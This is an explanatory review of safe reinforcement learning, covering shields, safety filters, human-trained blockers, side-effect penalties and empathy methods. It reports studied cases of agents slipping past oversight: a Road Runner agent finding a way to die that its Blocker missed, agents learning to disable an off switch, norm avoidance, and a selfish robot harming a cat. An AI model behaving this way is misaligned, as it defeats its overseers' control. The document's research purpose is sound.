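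The critic learns from recorded violations before the agent starts its task. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these violations by steering the agent at the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot had to pull out a block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times in a test with a physical surgical robot that had to move its tip past obstacles.

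Violations still happened, and in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when they did. This suggests that the critic usually detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy could not escape. Unlike a shield computed from a correct model, a learned filter comes with no proof that the agent will stay safe. It may also miss dangers unlike anything in its data.

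### How much must the designer know in advance?

A shield's guarantee depends on its model. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to cover everything the real system might do, and conclude that designers without such a model can't use provably safe methods. If the world departs from the model, a shield can do worse than warn too late, because it can stop blocking actions entirely. Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent, so from then on their shield permits every action. This makes sense mathematically, because the shield only has to work in worlds that match the model. But on a real landing, a designer would want the robot to stop as soon as it slid further than the model allowed.

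In three recent methods, a program learns part of the model but still needs some advance knowledge. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns it from samples before the agent starts. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes one that learns it while the agent acts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does the same for continuous motion.

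| | What the designer must supply | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | A simulator or past data, plus either a list of possible transitions or the smallest probability any of them can have | A limit on the probability of breaking the rule, with a chosen level of confidence |
| Brorholt and colleagues | A list of possible transitions | Nothing formal in the default version |
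| Goodall and Belardinelli | A backup controller, a region it can hold the system in, and bounds on disturbances | A minimum probability of staying safe, once the learned model is accurate enough |

**Robust shielding.** Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate a range for each transition probability. If a simulated robot takes a certain stride 100 times without slipping, its true slip rate could still be as high as about 3.6%, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 strides without a slip, the upper limit is about 0.04%. The shield uses the worst value in each range. If every slip means a fall and the designer accepts a 1% risk of falling, the shield blocks the stride after 100 trials and allows it after 10,000. In practice the ranges are wider, because the stated confidence must hold for all of them at once.

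The shield also tracks how much risk the agent may still take. If 5% remains and an action leads to one of two equally likely states, the shield can allow 10% in one state and none in the other. This permits more actions than a fixed limit on every step would.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested shields in two versions each of a grid world with bombs, a video-streaming buffer and the game Pacman, using up to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. In ordinary Pacman, the agent had to avoid the ghost with at least 95% probability. The shield's model ignored the coins, which left only 4,624 states. The robust shields met the required level of safety, but shields built as if the sampled rates were exact often missed it with small or moderate samples. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that the program could not build a robust shield. Each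 evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to check the 99% requirement in one of the grid tasks, so the case for the method rests mainly on its proofs.

The guarantee applies to the environment that the samples came from. A shield built with samples from an inaccurate simulator would therefore have no guarantee in the real system. If the simulator were accurate, the agent could make its mistakes in simulation instead of in the real system. The method is therefore most useful when the data come from earlier operation of the real system.

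**Adaptive shielding.** Brorholt and colleagues' agent explores from a fixed starting point, so it doesn't need a simulator that can start from any state. Every 1,000 episodes, the program updates its estimates and recomputes the shield. The shield allows an action if the estimated probability that the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps is at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose probability is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

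An adaptive shield was tested on five small tasks, each run 100 times. In one, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one. An agent trained without a shield took the risky road, and 40.1% of its final episodes were unsafe, compared with none for the shielded agent. In a task with checkpoints near a gravity well, 99.2% of final episodes were unsafe without the shield and about 4% with it. The shielded agents earned much less reward, 5.12 instead of 9.57 on the roads and 8.27 instead of 30.35 near the well.

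A shield that looked no more than 75 steps ahead let the agent take the risky road, and the same 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. Frequent updates could also reduce performance, because each one changes which actions the agent may take. In a task where an ant must walk around a predator, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the average reward from 5.27 to −10.74.

In a task where the agent had to avoid another aircraft, 8.3% of final episodes were unsafe even with the shield. The agent had collected most of its data on one imperfect route. The ranges were narrower there, which made the route look safer than unfamiliar ones, so the shield kept the agent on it.

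In **recovery-based shielding**, Goodall and Belardinelli use Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of error, which widens where data are scarce. Before the agent acts, the program predicts what would happen if the agent took the proposed action and a simple backup controller then ran for several steps. On the landing, the backup would brake. The program allows the action only if the whole range of predicted positions stays safe and ends in a region where the backup can keep the robot indefinitely. Otherwise, the backup takes over at once.

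Each check allows a tiny risk, and the risks add up. If the learned model is accurate and the risk is 1 in 10,000 per step, an episode of 1,000 steps has at least a 90% chance of staying safe. Early in training the model was inaccurate, and the agent broke some constraints.

By the end of training, Goodall and Belardinelli's shielded agents had no safety violations on any of ten tasks, averaged over five runs. The tasks included balancing a pole on a cart, steering around obstacles and keeping to a speed limit. Safety sometimes meant much less reward. On a task that rewarded moving the cart at a target speed, the shielded agent averaged 30.7, while an agent trained with CPO averaged 152 and stayed safe 98% of the time.

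The method reduces the need for a model but does not eliminate it, because someone has to design the backup controller. For a simulated hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the controller from the simulator's dynamics, which the learning agent was not supposed to know.

### What filters miss and what they block needlessly

A shield enforces only the rules it is given. Alshiekh and colleagues gave the submarine in Seaquest two rules. It had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it could not surface if it had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The shielded agent never broke either rule, but its score did not improve. Neither rule covered the other objects that can destroy the submarine, so the shield did nothing to prevent those losses.

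According to Krasowski and colleagues, designers often weaken the specification so that it doesn't cover accidents that other people make unavoidable. A self-driving car that has stopped correctly then counts as safe even if another car runs into it. This is a fair way to assign blame, but the passengers can still get hurt.

A correct rule also fails if the filter has the wrong information about the current state. In cell 3, the landing robot is safe at speed 2 but cannot be saved at speed 3, so if its speed sensor reads one unit too low, the filter can mistake the second state for the first. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the filter can observe the full state to within a known precision. Goodall and Belardinelli allow for noisy sensors but require the size of the noise to be known. Steven Pete's habit of checking himself after a fall had a similar gap, because he could not see the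 fractures in his spine.

Filters can also be too cautious for the agent to learn its task. Brorholt and colleagues point out that a shield built from uncertain estimates cannot distinguish known risky actions from untried ones. It blocks both, so the agent never collects the data that would show an untried action to be harmless. An agent that fears a harmless patch of carpet has the same problem, because it never goes there to learn that the carpet is safe.

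The researchers let random exploration ignore the shield. When they made it obey the shield, agents in two of the five tasks missed better routes. But with exploration at 5%, an agent takes about five unfiltered actions in every 100 steps, and if a real robot were on a stair landing, one of those actions could send it down the stairs.

A shield can be so cautious that it overrides the agent at every step. This happened with Goodall and Belardinelli's hopping robot because the backup controller could reliably hold the robot only in a small region around its resting position. The robot earned all 1,000 points available for staying upright, but the policy it had learned never controlled its movements.

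## Does an agent trained behind a filter learn to be safe?

Goodall and Belardinelli's hopping robot may have learned nothing about balance, which does no harm while its backup controller works. But filters can miss dangers, and engineers sometimes want to remove them after training because they are slow to run or need accurate sensors. In either case, an agent that has learned to avoid what the filter blocks would be much safer than one that has relied on the filter to stop it.

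### Blocking against punishment in three Atari games

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues compared blocking an agent's catastrophic actions with only taking away reward for them. They chose one kind of catastrophe for each of three Atari games. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. An overseer could prevent any of these by correcting the agent's action at the last moment.

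For the first four and a half hours, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked and penalised every catastrophic action. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the human's decisions and took over for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. The researchers set it to err towards blocking harmless actions rather than allowing catastrophic ones.

The comparison agents received the penalty but had no Blocker. In Pong, the comparison agent also began training with a human blocking its catastrophes, as the agent with the Blocker had. The penalty in Pong and Road Runner was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the learning method reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not be that large, and the comparison is less fair.

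Agents with neither a Blocker nor a penalty caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Agents with a Blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and in Road Runner they died about once in 10,000 frames, compared with once in 200 without oversight. The penalised agents did far better than agents with no oversight, but they kept causing catastrophes in all three games, at a rate that did not seem to be falling to zero. They also learned more slowly than the blocked agents and scored much lower.

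The blocked agents also received penalties, so the experiment measured the effect of adding blocking to a penalty, not the effect of blocking alone. It was therefore not quite a direct comparison between an internal and an external safeguard.

### Why the penalised agent kept relapsing

The Blocker prevented catastrophes in Pong, but Saunders and colleagues could still count how often the agent attempted one. After mastering the game, it attempted about 0.012 per episode, or one in every 83. The agent chose its actions partly at random, which might have caused some of these attempts, or further learning might have been damaging what it already knew. To find out, they removed the randomness, switched off learning, or did both. The table gives attempted catastrophes per episode.

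| | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| No random choices | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing only the randomness raised the rate. It fell only when the agent stopped learning, which suggests catastrophic forgetting. In an ordinary agent that had mastered Pong, the probability of taking a catastrophic action kept drifting between about one in a billion and 0.3. This drift may also explain the high rate of 0.079 without randomness. If the network briefly ranks a catastrophic action first, an agent without randomness will choose it every time until the network changes again.

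The Pong agents updated their networks every 20 steps, using only their most recent experience. Once an agent played safely, it stopped receiving penalties, so it forgot what to avoid and had to relearn it by making the mistake again. The agent trained with penalties alone did this by causing a real catastrophe. The blocked agent was penalised for an attempt that never reached the game, so its relearning did no harm.

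An engineer could freeze the network after training, which would suit an unchanging game like Pong, but a robot may need to keep learning as its surroundings change or its joints wear. Another remedy is to keep a record of old mistakes, as intrinsic fear does with its danger buffer. *FAITH* (2026) instead keeps training its filter on old unsafe and nearly unsafe moments, while the policy that pursues the task learns only from recent experience and gets no penalty for danger. The policy can then forget old dangers without causing harm, as long as the filter retains what it learned and stays in place.

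*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern of good scores and continuing accidents seen in 2017. In a small world with lava, an agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. This was not necessarily due to forgetting, since the reward may have outweighed the risk.

### What the Blocker missed, and what it cost

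Agents in Road Runner sometimes learn to die on purpose. Dying at the right time makes them repeat part of the first level, where they can earn more points than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. But after 16 million frames, the agent found another way to die that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

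The penalty didn't help, because it also depended on the Blocker detecting the danger. The psychiatric ward had a similar problem when its staff relied on the pain signal that the patient lacked. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and then retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe, even when the researchers tested it with an agent trained to seek catastrophes.

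A reliable Blocker needs many examples of attempted catastrophes, and a human has to watch all the uneventful play between them. The human's working time is therefore

time per frame × frames watched per attempt × attempts needed.

In Pong, a person had to watch the agent for a little over four hours (0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples). The agent was still clumsy, so it supplied examples quickly. After it had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a game with ledges spread over many rooms would take at least a year.

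The researchers ran into this problem early, in Space Invaders. When the human stopped the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and for many episodes never went near the other two. Waiting for examples near those barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right.

They suggest that the human could take breaks while the agent is far from danger, or that the agent could deliberately attempt many catastrophes early on, while the human is there to stop them. The first suggestion needs a very reliable way to recognise unfamiliar situations, because missing even one could lead to a catastrophe.

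### What feedback should a blocked agent get?

Suppose the robot on the landing proposes to accelerate in cell 2, and the filter makes it brake. The robot moves safely to cell 3 and earns a reward of 1. The table uses a penalty of 5 and shows what the training software would record under each of the four options that Krasowski and colleagues compared.

| Feedback | What the robot learns from | Its lesson about accelerating |
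|---|---|---|
| None | Accelerate, reward 1 | It works well |
| Penalty | Accelerate, reward −4 | Avoid it |
| Substituted action | Brake, reward 1 | None |
| Both | Accelerate, reward −4; brake, reward 1 | Avoid it, and brake instead |

If the robot gets no feedback about the filter's substitutions, it attributes the results of braking to accelerating. It doesn't learn to prefer braking, because both proposals lead to the same place and the same reward. Recording the substituted action corrects this mistake, but the robot still doesn't learn what accelerating would have done.

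Krasowski and colleagues tested the options on a simulated quadrotor. The penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, whether the filter replaced an unsafe action with a random safe one or projected it to the nearest safe one. Penalised agents also got more reward than the average agent without a filter. A constant penalty was enough, so there was no need to measure how unsafe each proposed action was.

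Training on the substituted action helped when the filter used projection but hurt when it used replacement. Krasowski and colleagues think this is because a random replacement can be far from anything the agent would have chosen. Some algorithms, such as PPO, assume that their data come from the agent's current policy, and recording such an action as the agent's own violates that assumption. The researchers recommend using the penalty where possible, and the substituted action only with algorithms that can learn from another policy's behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises that the part of the agent that estimates values should learn from both the executed action and the proposed one.

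The case for a penalty is fairly good, but the benchmark covered only simple balancing tasks. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an agent in a more complex task might exploit the penalty, or learn to act safely while neglecting the task. Fewer interventions suggest that the agent had learned to propose safer actions, but because the filter stayed on throughout, we can't tell how the agent would behave without it.

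Projection creates another difficulty, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls action aliasing. If a filter limits a robot to a speed of 2, proposals of 3 and 5 both become 2 and have identical results, so the agent can't learn from them that 3 was closer to being safe or that it should propose lower speeds. A penalty equal to the square of the correction would be 1 for the first proposal and 9 for the second, so the agent could learn to slow down. The paper finds that aliasing does more damage when the projection is part of the agent's policy than when it is part of the environment, and it uses penalties to reduce the damage in both cases.

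What an agent learns behind a filter also depends on its learning rule. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that Q-learning learns the policy that would be best without any filter, if it records the actions that were executed. Methods that simply search for the policy with the highest total reward learn one that is suited to the filter and may rely on it. Q-learning therefore looks like the better choice if the filter will later be removed.

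However, the proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, and a filter that always stops the robot at the top step prevents that. The estimated value of going over the edge would stay where it started, unless the network happened to generalize from similar states.

Ignoring overrides has another drawback. In one of Langlois and Everitt's tests, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. Q-learning left the switch alone, while methods that took interruptions into account learned to disable it. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning drank the whisky because it ignored the loss of control too. A designer who wants an agent to accept interruptions but avoid damaging itself needs a learning rule that treats the two differently.

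### Taking the filter away

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated agents to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. Some trained behind a filter based on a control barrier function, and some were penalized for proposing actions that the filter would have corrected. The table gives success rates in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
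|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the agent that had trained with only a filter did worse than an agent that had never had one. The ordinary reward included a small penalty for collisions, but the filter prevented collisions during training, so this agent never learned from that penalty.

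In Yang, Werner and colleagues' test, nearly all the safety that remained came from the penalty. Adding the filter during training raised the later success rate by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The gap was wider when random disturbances affected the agent's movements, with success rates of 91.7% after training with the filter and 87.6% after training without it. The filter helped mainly during training, when it prevented violations and sped up learning.

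The same team trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both safeguards, then ran the real robot without a filter. It steered around obstacles even when commanded to walk into them. It also climbed 30-centimetre steps, where a robot trained with neither safeguard stumbled. These demonstrations don't give a failure rate. In the much simpler navigation task, the agent still failed about 7% of the time without its filter, which would be far too often for a robot climbing stairs.

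The size of the penalty for corrected actions can determine whether an agent manages without the filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted area. They filtered its actions, started each episode from a safe state, and reduced its reward in proportion to the square of each correction. The highest possible score was 250.

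| Penalty weight | Score with the filter | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A penalty weight of 1 gave the drone its best score with the filter, but without the filter it could barely follow the path. A weight of 10 lowered the score by only a few points and made the drone's flying far less dependent on the filter. A designer therefore needs to know whether the filter will stay in place when choosing the penalty weight.

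The score measured only how closely the drone followed the path, so even the higher scores without a filter don't show that the drone was safe. Every agent broke the limits once the filter was removed, though larger penalties reduced the number of violations. During training, filtered agents broke the limits in about 0.2% of steps, compared with 67% to 83% for agents without a filter, most of which were penalized for violations. The filtered agents still broke the limits occasionally because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened them so that the filter could always find a solution.

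An engineer can also withdraw the filter gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tested this in six grid worlds where the agent could see only part of its surroundings. The filter was always on for the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes. It was then either removed at once or applied with a steadily falling probability, so that the agent occasionally experienced the result of a forbidden action.

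On average, sudden removal of the shield led to 1,867 violations during learning and 502 afterwards, while gradual removal led to 27 and 5. Agents that never had a shield caused 3,153 and 1,023, and those that kept it caused none. Gradual removal teaches the agent well but allows a few real mistakes. The paper recommends it for shields that are too cautious, where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical. It is unsuitable where a single violation would be catastrophic.

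Researchers still disagree about whether a trained agent needs its filter. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) says that a shield can be removed once the agent has learned an optimal policy, but it also describes keeping the shield as a monitor when that policy has no safety guarantee. However, a policy can be optimal behind a filter and still propose dangerous actions. If the filter silently turns acceleration into braking, the agent does equally well by proposing either one, but without the filter, an agent that proposes to accelerate will accelerate.

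*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) argues that ordinary shielded training does not make the policy itself safe. The guarantee covers only the filtered action, so the shield must stay in place after training. The paper proposes alternating between training the policy for performance and training it towards safe actions, and tests this on simulated racing. The method's guarantee applies only to states in the training data, so it would not cover a car in an unfamiliar situation.

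Keeping the filter on after training need not make the agent worse at its task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that training behind a suitable filter does not lower the best performance the agent can eventually reach within the safety limits, provided the same filter stays on afterwards. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter during and after training, so that the agent learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. Where a single failure is unacceptable, the better-supported choice is to keep the filter and add a penalty so that the agent seldom needs it.

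### A child behind a stair gate

A stair gate protects a child with CIP much as a silent filter protects an agent. It prevents the fall, but the child learns little from it about stairs without a gate. Parents therefore add instruction, and the British girl who bit her fingers stopped after adults taught her and reasoned with her.

The comparison with children does not extend to reasoning. A parent can explain that a fall breaks bones even if it doesn't hurt, and an older child can apply this to ladders and trees. The agents in these experiments received only numbers or substituted actions and had to discover the pattern through repeated trials. Saunders and colleagues suggest recording explanations of why an action is catastrophic, but mainly to help the Blocker learn.

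The child's rule may also last longer. Steven Pete practises his rule whenever he knocks into something and says "ouch", whether or not he is injured, whereas the Pong agent had nothing to practise on once it played well. But parents can't follow their child around for life, while an engineer can leave a filter running for as long as the robot operates.

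## Which safeguards protect others as well as the agent?

A robot that has learned to protect itself on the stairs may still knock over a child. If the collision doesn't damage the robot, an artificial pain signal won't teach it to avoid the next one. Self-protection keeps other people safe only when the same accident would hurt both sides, as in a head-on crash between two cars.

Self-protection sometimes makes an agent more dangerous to others. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) put a simulated robot in a room with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned 1 point for every step it stayed in working order, up to 500 steps. When they collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. Harm to the robot ended the episode, while harm to the cat removed it from the room. The more selfishly the researchers trained the robot, the more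 often it harmed the cat. Harming the cat helped the robot survive, because the cat was the only danger in the room.

An external constraint can protect the cat whether or not hitting it would hurt the robot. The designer can penalize the collision or write a safety specification that forbids it. But the designer has to anticipate the danger to cats, and the agent may find a way around the rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) warns that agents trained to follow norms are prone to "norm avoidance", making a norm inapplicable instead of obeying it. For example, a robot that must wait whenever someone is in the corridor might learn to shut the corridor door first to keep people out. A filter that enforced only the waiting rule would allow this.

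Designers would have fewer specific harms to list if the agent minded harm to others in general, as most people do. People with congenital insensitivity to pain (CIP) offer some evidence on whether minding harm to others requires having felt pain oneself.

### Judging pain without having felt it

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, compared people with CIP with people who feel pain normally. According to Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog post about the study, 12 people with CIP took part. They rated how much various events would hurt, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. They also rated faces in pain and video clips of accidents, including a skateboarder falling on their back and a boxer badly straining an ankle. The clips did not include the injured person's face or any audible reaction.

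The people with CIP rated the described events and the faces much as the comparison group did, but they gave the accidents lower and more variable ratings and found them less unpleasant to watch. Among people with CIP, those who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy also judged others' pain to be greater. The comparison group showed no such link.

People with congenital insensitivity to pain (CIP) had apparently learned which events hurt and how a person in pain looks, but they tended to underestimate an injury when they saw the accident without the victim's reaction. A robot that recognised harm only from cries and grimaces would have a more serious version of this problem, because a person it had knocked unconscious would show neither. The study measured judgements, though, not how people with CIP treat others.

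In a second study, Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron scanned the brains of 13 people with CIP and 13 without it while they watched faces in pain and injuries to body parts (Jarrett, 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*). In both groups, the sight of pain activated the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two regions that also respond to a person's own pain. Danziger told Science News that the team had expected a huge difference (*I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*).

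The groups did differ in regions along the midline of the brain that help people take another's perspective. Activity there rose with empathy scores only in people with CIP. Danziger's team suggests that people with CIP work out what the other person feels, perhaps by drawing on emotional pain such as grief. Greater activity in the insula and mid-cingulate cortex went with greater physical arousal only in the comparison group, which suggests that this group's reaction was more bodily.

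This does not clearly show that a person's own pain is irrelevant to empathy. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* notes that the two shared regions may respond to anything that stands out, and that the brain may develop differently in someone who has never felt pain. It also reports that hypnosis that dulled people's own pain weakened their brain responses to other people's pain. People with CIP also differ from one another. In Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, Paul, who has never felt pain, says he finds it hard to show empathy to someone who is hurting.

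### Rats that stop shocking a neighbour

Another animal's distress can also work as an aversive signal. Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, let rats choose between two levers that each delivered a sugar pellet. In the main experiment, one lever was harder to press than the other. Once a rat showed a preference for one lever, pressing that lever also shocked a rat in the next compartment. Most of the choosing rats had earlier received four shocks themselves.

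In the main group, 9 of 24 rats clearly switched away from the lever that caused shocks, cutting their use of it by 25% to 80%. The table compares them with other groups.

| What the preferred lever did | Rats | Rats that clearly switched |
|---|---|---|
| Shocked the neighbour | 24 | 9 |
| Caused no shocks | 14 | 1 |
| Had no influence on when the neighbour got shocks | 8 | 0 |
| Shocked the neighbour, but gave 2 pellets instead of 1 | 7 | 3 |
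| Shocked the neighbour, but gave 3 pellets instead of 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Shocked the neighbour, but the choosing rat had never been shocked | 14 | 2 |

Neighbours in the third row showed similar distress, but rats switched levers only when their own choice caused the shock. They would give up one pellet to prevent it but not two, so their aversion worked like a modest penalty that a large enough reward could outweigh. Habit also weakened the aversion. As a group, 21 rats with long training and a strong preference for one lever did not switch.

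Having been shocked themselves seemed to make rats more careful with others, but Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues urge caution because the evidence was moderate and the difference was clear only on the first day. They also injected some rats with a drug that temporarily silenced part of the anterior cingulate cortex, which contains neurons that respond both to a rat's own pain and to another's distress. These rats switched less than rats injected with salt water.

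The rats may have changed levers without caring about their neighbours. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues point out that the neighbour's reaction may have been unpleasant for the rat at the lever, or made it afraid for itself. Rats also change levers to avoid loud noises and bright lights.

A selfish motive of this kind can protect a victim only if the agent notices the victim's distress. It would also give the agent a reason to get away from the noise instead of stopping the harm, much as Brand's patient Charles disconnected a wire to avoid a shock.

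*Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025), a review, says the finding still needs more replication. It describes a later experiment in which rats had to choose between getting food while another rat was shocked and getting no food with no shock. Females tended to give more shocks than males, whereas Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues had found no sex difference.

### Imagining the other's place

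To make their robot spare the cat, Bussmann and colleagues trained it to imagine swapping places. One network learns the robot's own values *Q* in the usual way, with target *y*. A second network chooses the actions, and learns from a different target:

*y*ₑₘₚ = β*y* + (1 − β)γ max *Q*(*s*′ₑₘₚ, *a*′).

Here *s*′ₑₘₚ is the next state with the robot and the cat swapped, and β is the robot's selfishness. At β = 1 the robot considers only itself, and at β = 0 it considers only what it would want in the cat's place.

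Suppose a move that leads to a collision is worth 20 to the robot, and keeping clear is worth 18 because the cat remains a danger. In the cat's place, the robot would expect a discounted value of 2 after the collision move and 18 after keeping clear. At β = 0.5, the collision move scores 11 and keeping clear scores 18, so the robot keeps clear. It would still hit the cat if β were above about 0.89.

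Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time. A fixed penalty of 100 for harming the cat also reduced harm, so this test gives little reason to prefer empathy when the designer already knows what to forbid. Empathy could be more useful for preventing harms that nobody has listed.

A second test involved sharing nine batteries with a simulated human. Each one's first battery was worth 1, its second 0.9, its third 0.8 and so on. A selfish robot hoarded them. Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller total divided by the combined total. If the robot took six batteries and the human three, their totals would be 4.5 and 2.7, and equality would be 0.75. Equality was highest at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25, the robot ended up with less than the human.

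The method fails when the two agents value different things. A robot may value being plugged into a wall socket, for example, but a cat doesn't. Overlooking a harm could be worse. A robot that heat can't damage would judge it harmless to hand someone a scalding pan. Bussmann and colleagues also wrote the swapping procedure by hand, and the procedure could locate the cat even when the robot couldn't see it.

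They suggest letting the other agent signal when something has hurt it, which would give the robot a cue like those people with CIP get from faces. *EMOTE* (2023) instead trains a network to translate the other agent's situation into an equivalent one for the learner. In one game, where each agent had its own pellets to collect, the network learned to represent the other agent's pellets as the learner's own. It replaced the learner's pellet, which the other agent ignored, with bare floor. This corrects some misplaced sympathy, but the other agent's behaviour may reveal little about a danger it hasn't noticed.

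### Counting what others gain and lose

An agent doesn't have to imagine itself in someone else's place if it has an estimate of what they value. In the method of Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, the agent earns its ordinary reward *r*₁ until it finishes its task. Its last reward also depends on the state *s*′ in which it leaves the world:

last reward = α₁*r*₁ + γα₂ Σ *P*(*V*)*V*(*s*′).

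Each *V* is a possible measure of how good that state is for others, and *P*(*V*) is its probability. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and everyone else's, respectively. When several agents act at once, a simpler version adds α₂ times the others' reward at every step.

The test of the simpler version used two agents that each had to make a box in a factory with only one key. The first agent could leave with the key, return it on the way out, or let the second agent use it first. The second agent followed a fixed policy, and α₁ was 1.

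| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key after use | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Very little concern for the second agent is therefore enough to prevent most of the harm. Letting the second agent go first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the second's by 8, so their combined reward stays the same.

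Too much concern for one agent can hurt another. In a second example, a garden's owner loses 20 whenever anybody walks through it. An agent that multiplies the owner's losses by a coefficient of 1 walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, the agent spends 50 on a fence, because it would count the loss caused by the next passer-by as 200. The fence forces that passer-by to take a longer route.

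A designer can also penalize the agent for making things worse without rewarding it for making them better. To do this, the designer replaces *V*(*s*′) with the smaller of *V*(*s*′) and *V*(*s*₀), the value of the starting state. In a test where agents left a doll for others to play with, the ordinary version moved the doll closer to most of them. The cautious version left it where it was, because moving it would have put it further from one agent.

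Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. An agent that expects a large loss at the end of its task may avoid finishing. They prove that this won't happen if there is no discounting, every step has a cost and the agent can always finish, but many tasks don't meet these conditions. The method also needs realistic estimates of what others value, and they don't explain how to get these estimates. Agents may measure rewards on very different scales, so a coefficient of 1 doesn't necessarily mean equal concern. A negative coefficient would make the agent try to harm others.

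### Penalising side effects

A designer who doesn't know what others value can penalise the agent for changing the world more than necessary. The usual formula is

*r* − *w* × *d*(*s*′, *b*),

where *d* measures how far the new state *s*′ is from a baseline *b*, and *w* is the weight on that difference.

If the baseline *b* is the starting state, the robot loses reward when somebody else moves a chair, and may learn to put the chair back. If *b* is the state the world would be in had the robot never acted, the robot can be penalised again for a broken vase at every later step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) therefore compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so the robot is penalised for the vase only once. It estimates how the action would change several values and penalises only the losses.

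With this baseline, an agent is never penalized for doing nothing. A robot that only watched a child crawl towards the stairs would lose no reward, whereas an agent that counted the child's losses would have a reason to step in.

Another weakness is that some methods measure change only by how it affects the agent. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards the agent for keeping its own ability to complete possible later tasks. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that this leaves out what other agents can do. An agent that carries the only key to a factory can still enter, so it may lose nothing by this measure while everyone else is locked out. A general penalty on change also discourages side effects that everybody would welcome.

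*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) found early results promising but concluded that important problems remained unsolved. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) advises developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty. It adds that a penalty may reduce performance on the main task, which gives competing companies a reason to cut corners.

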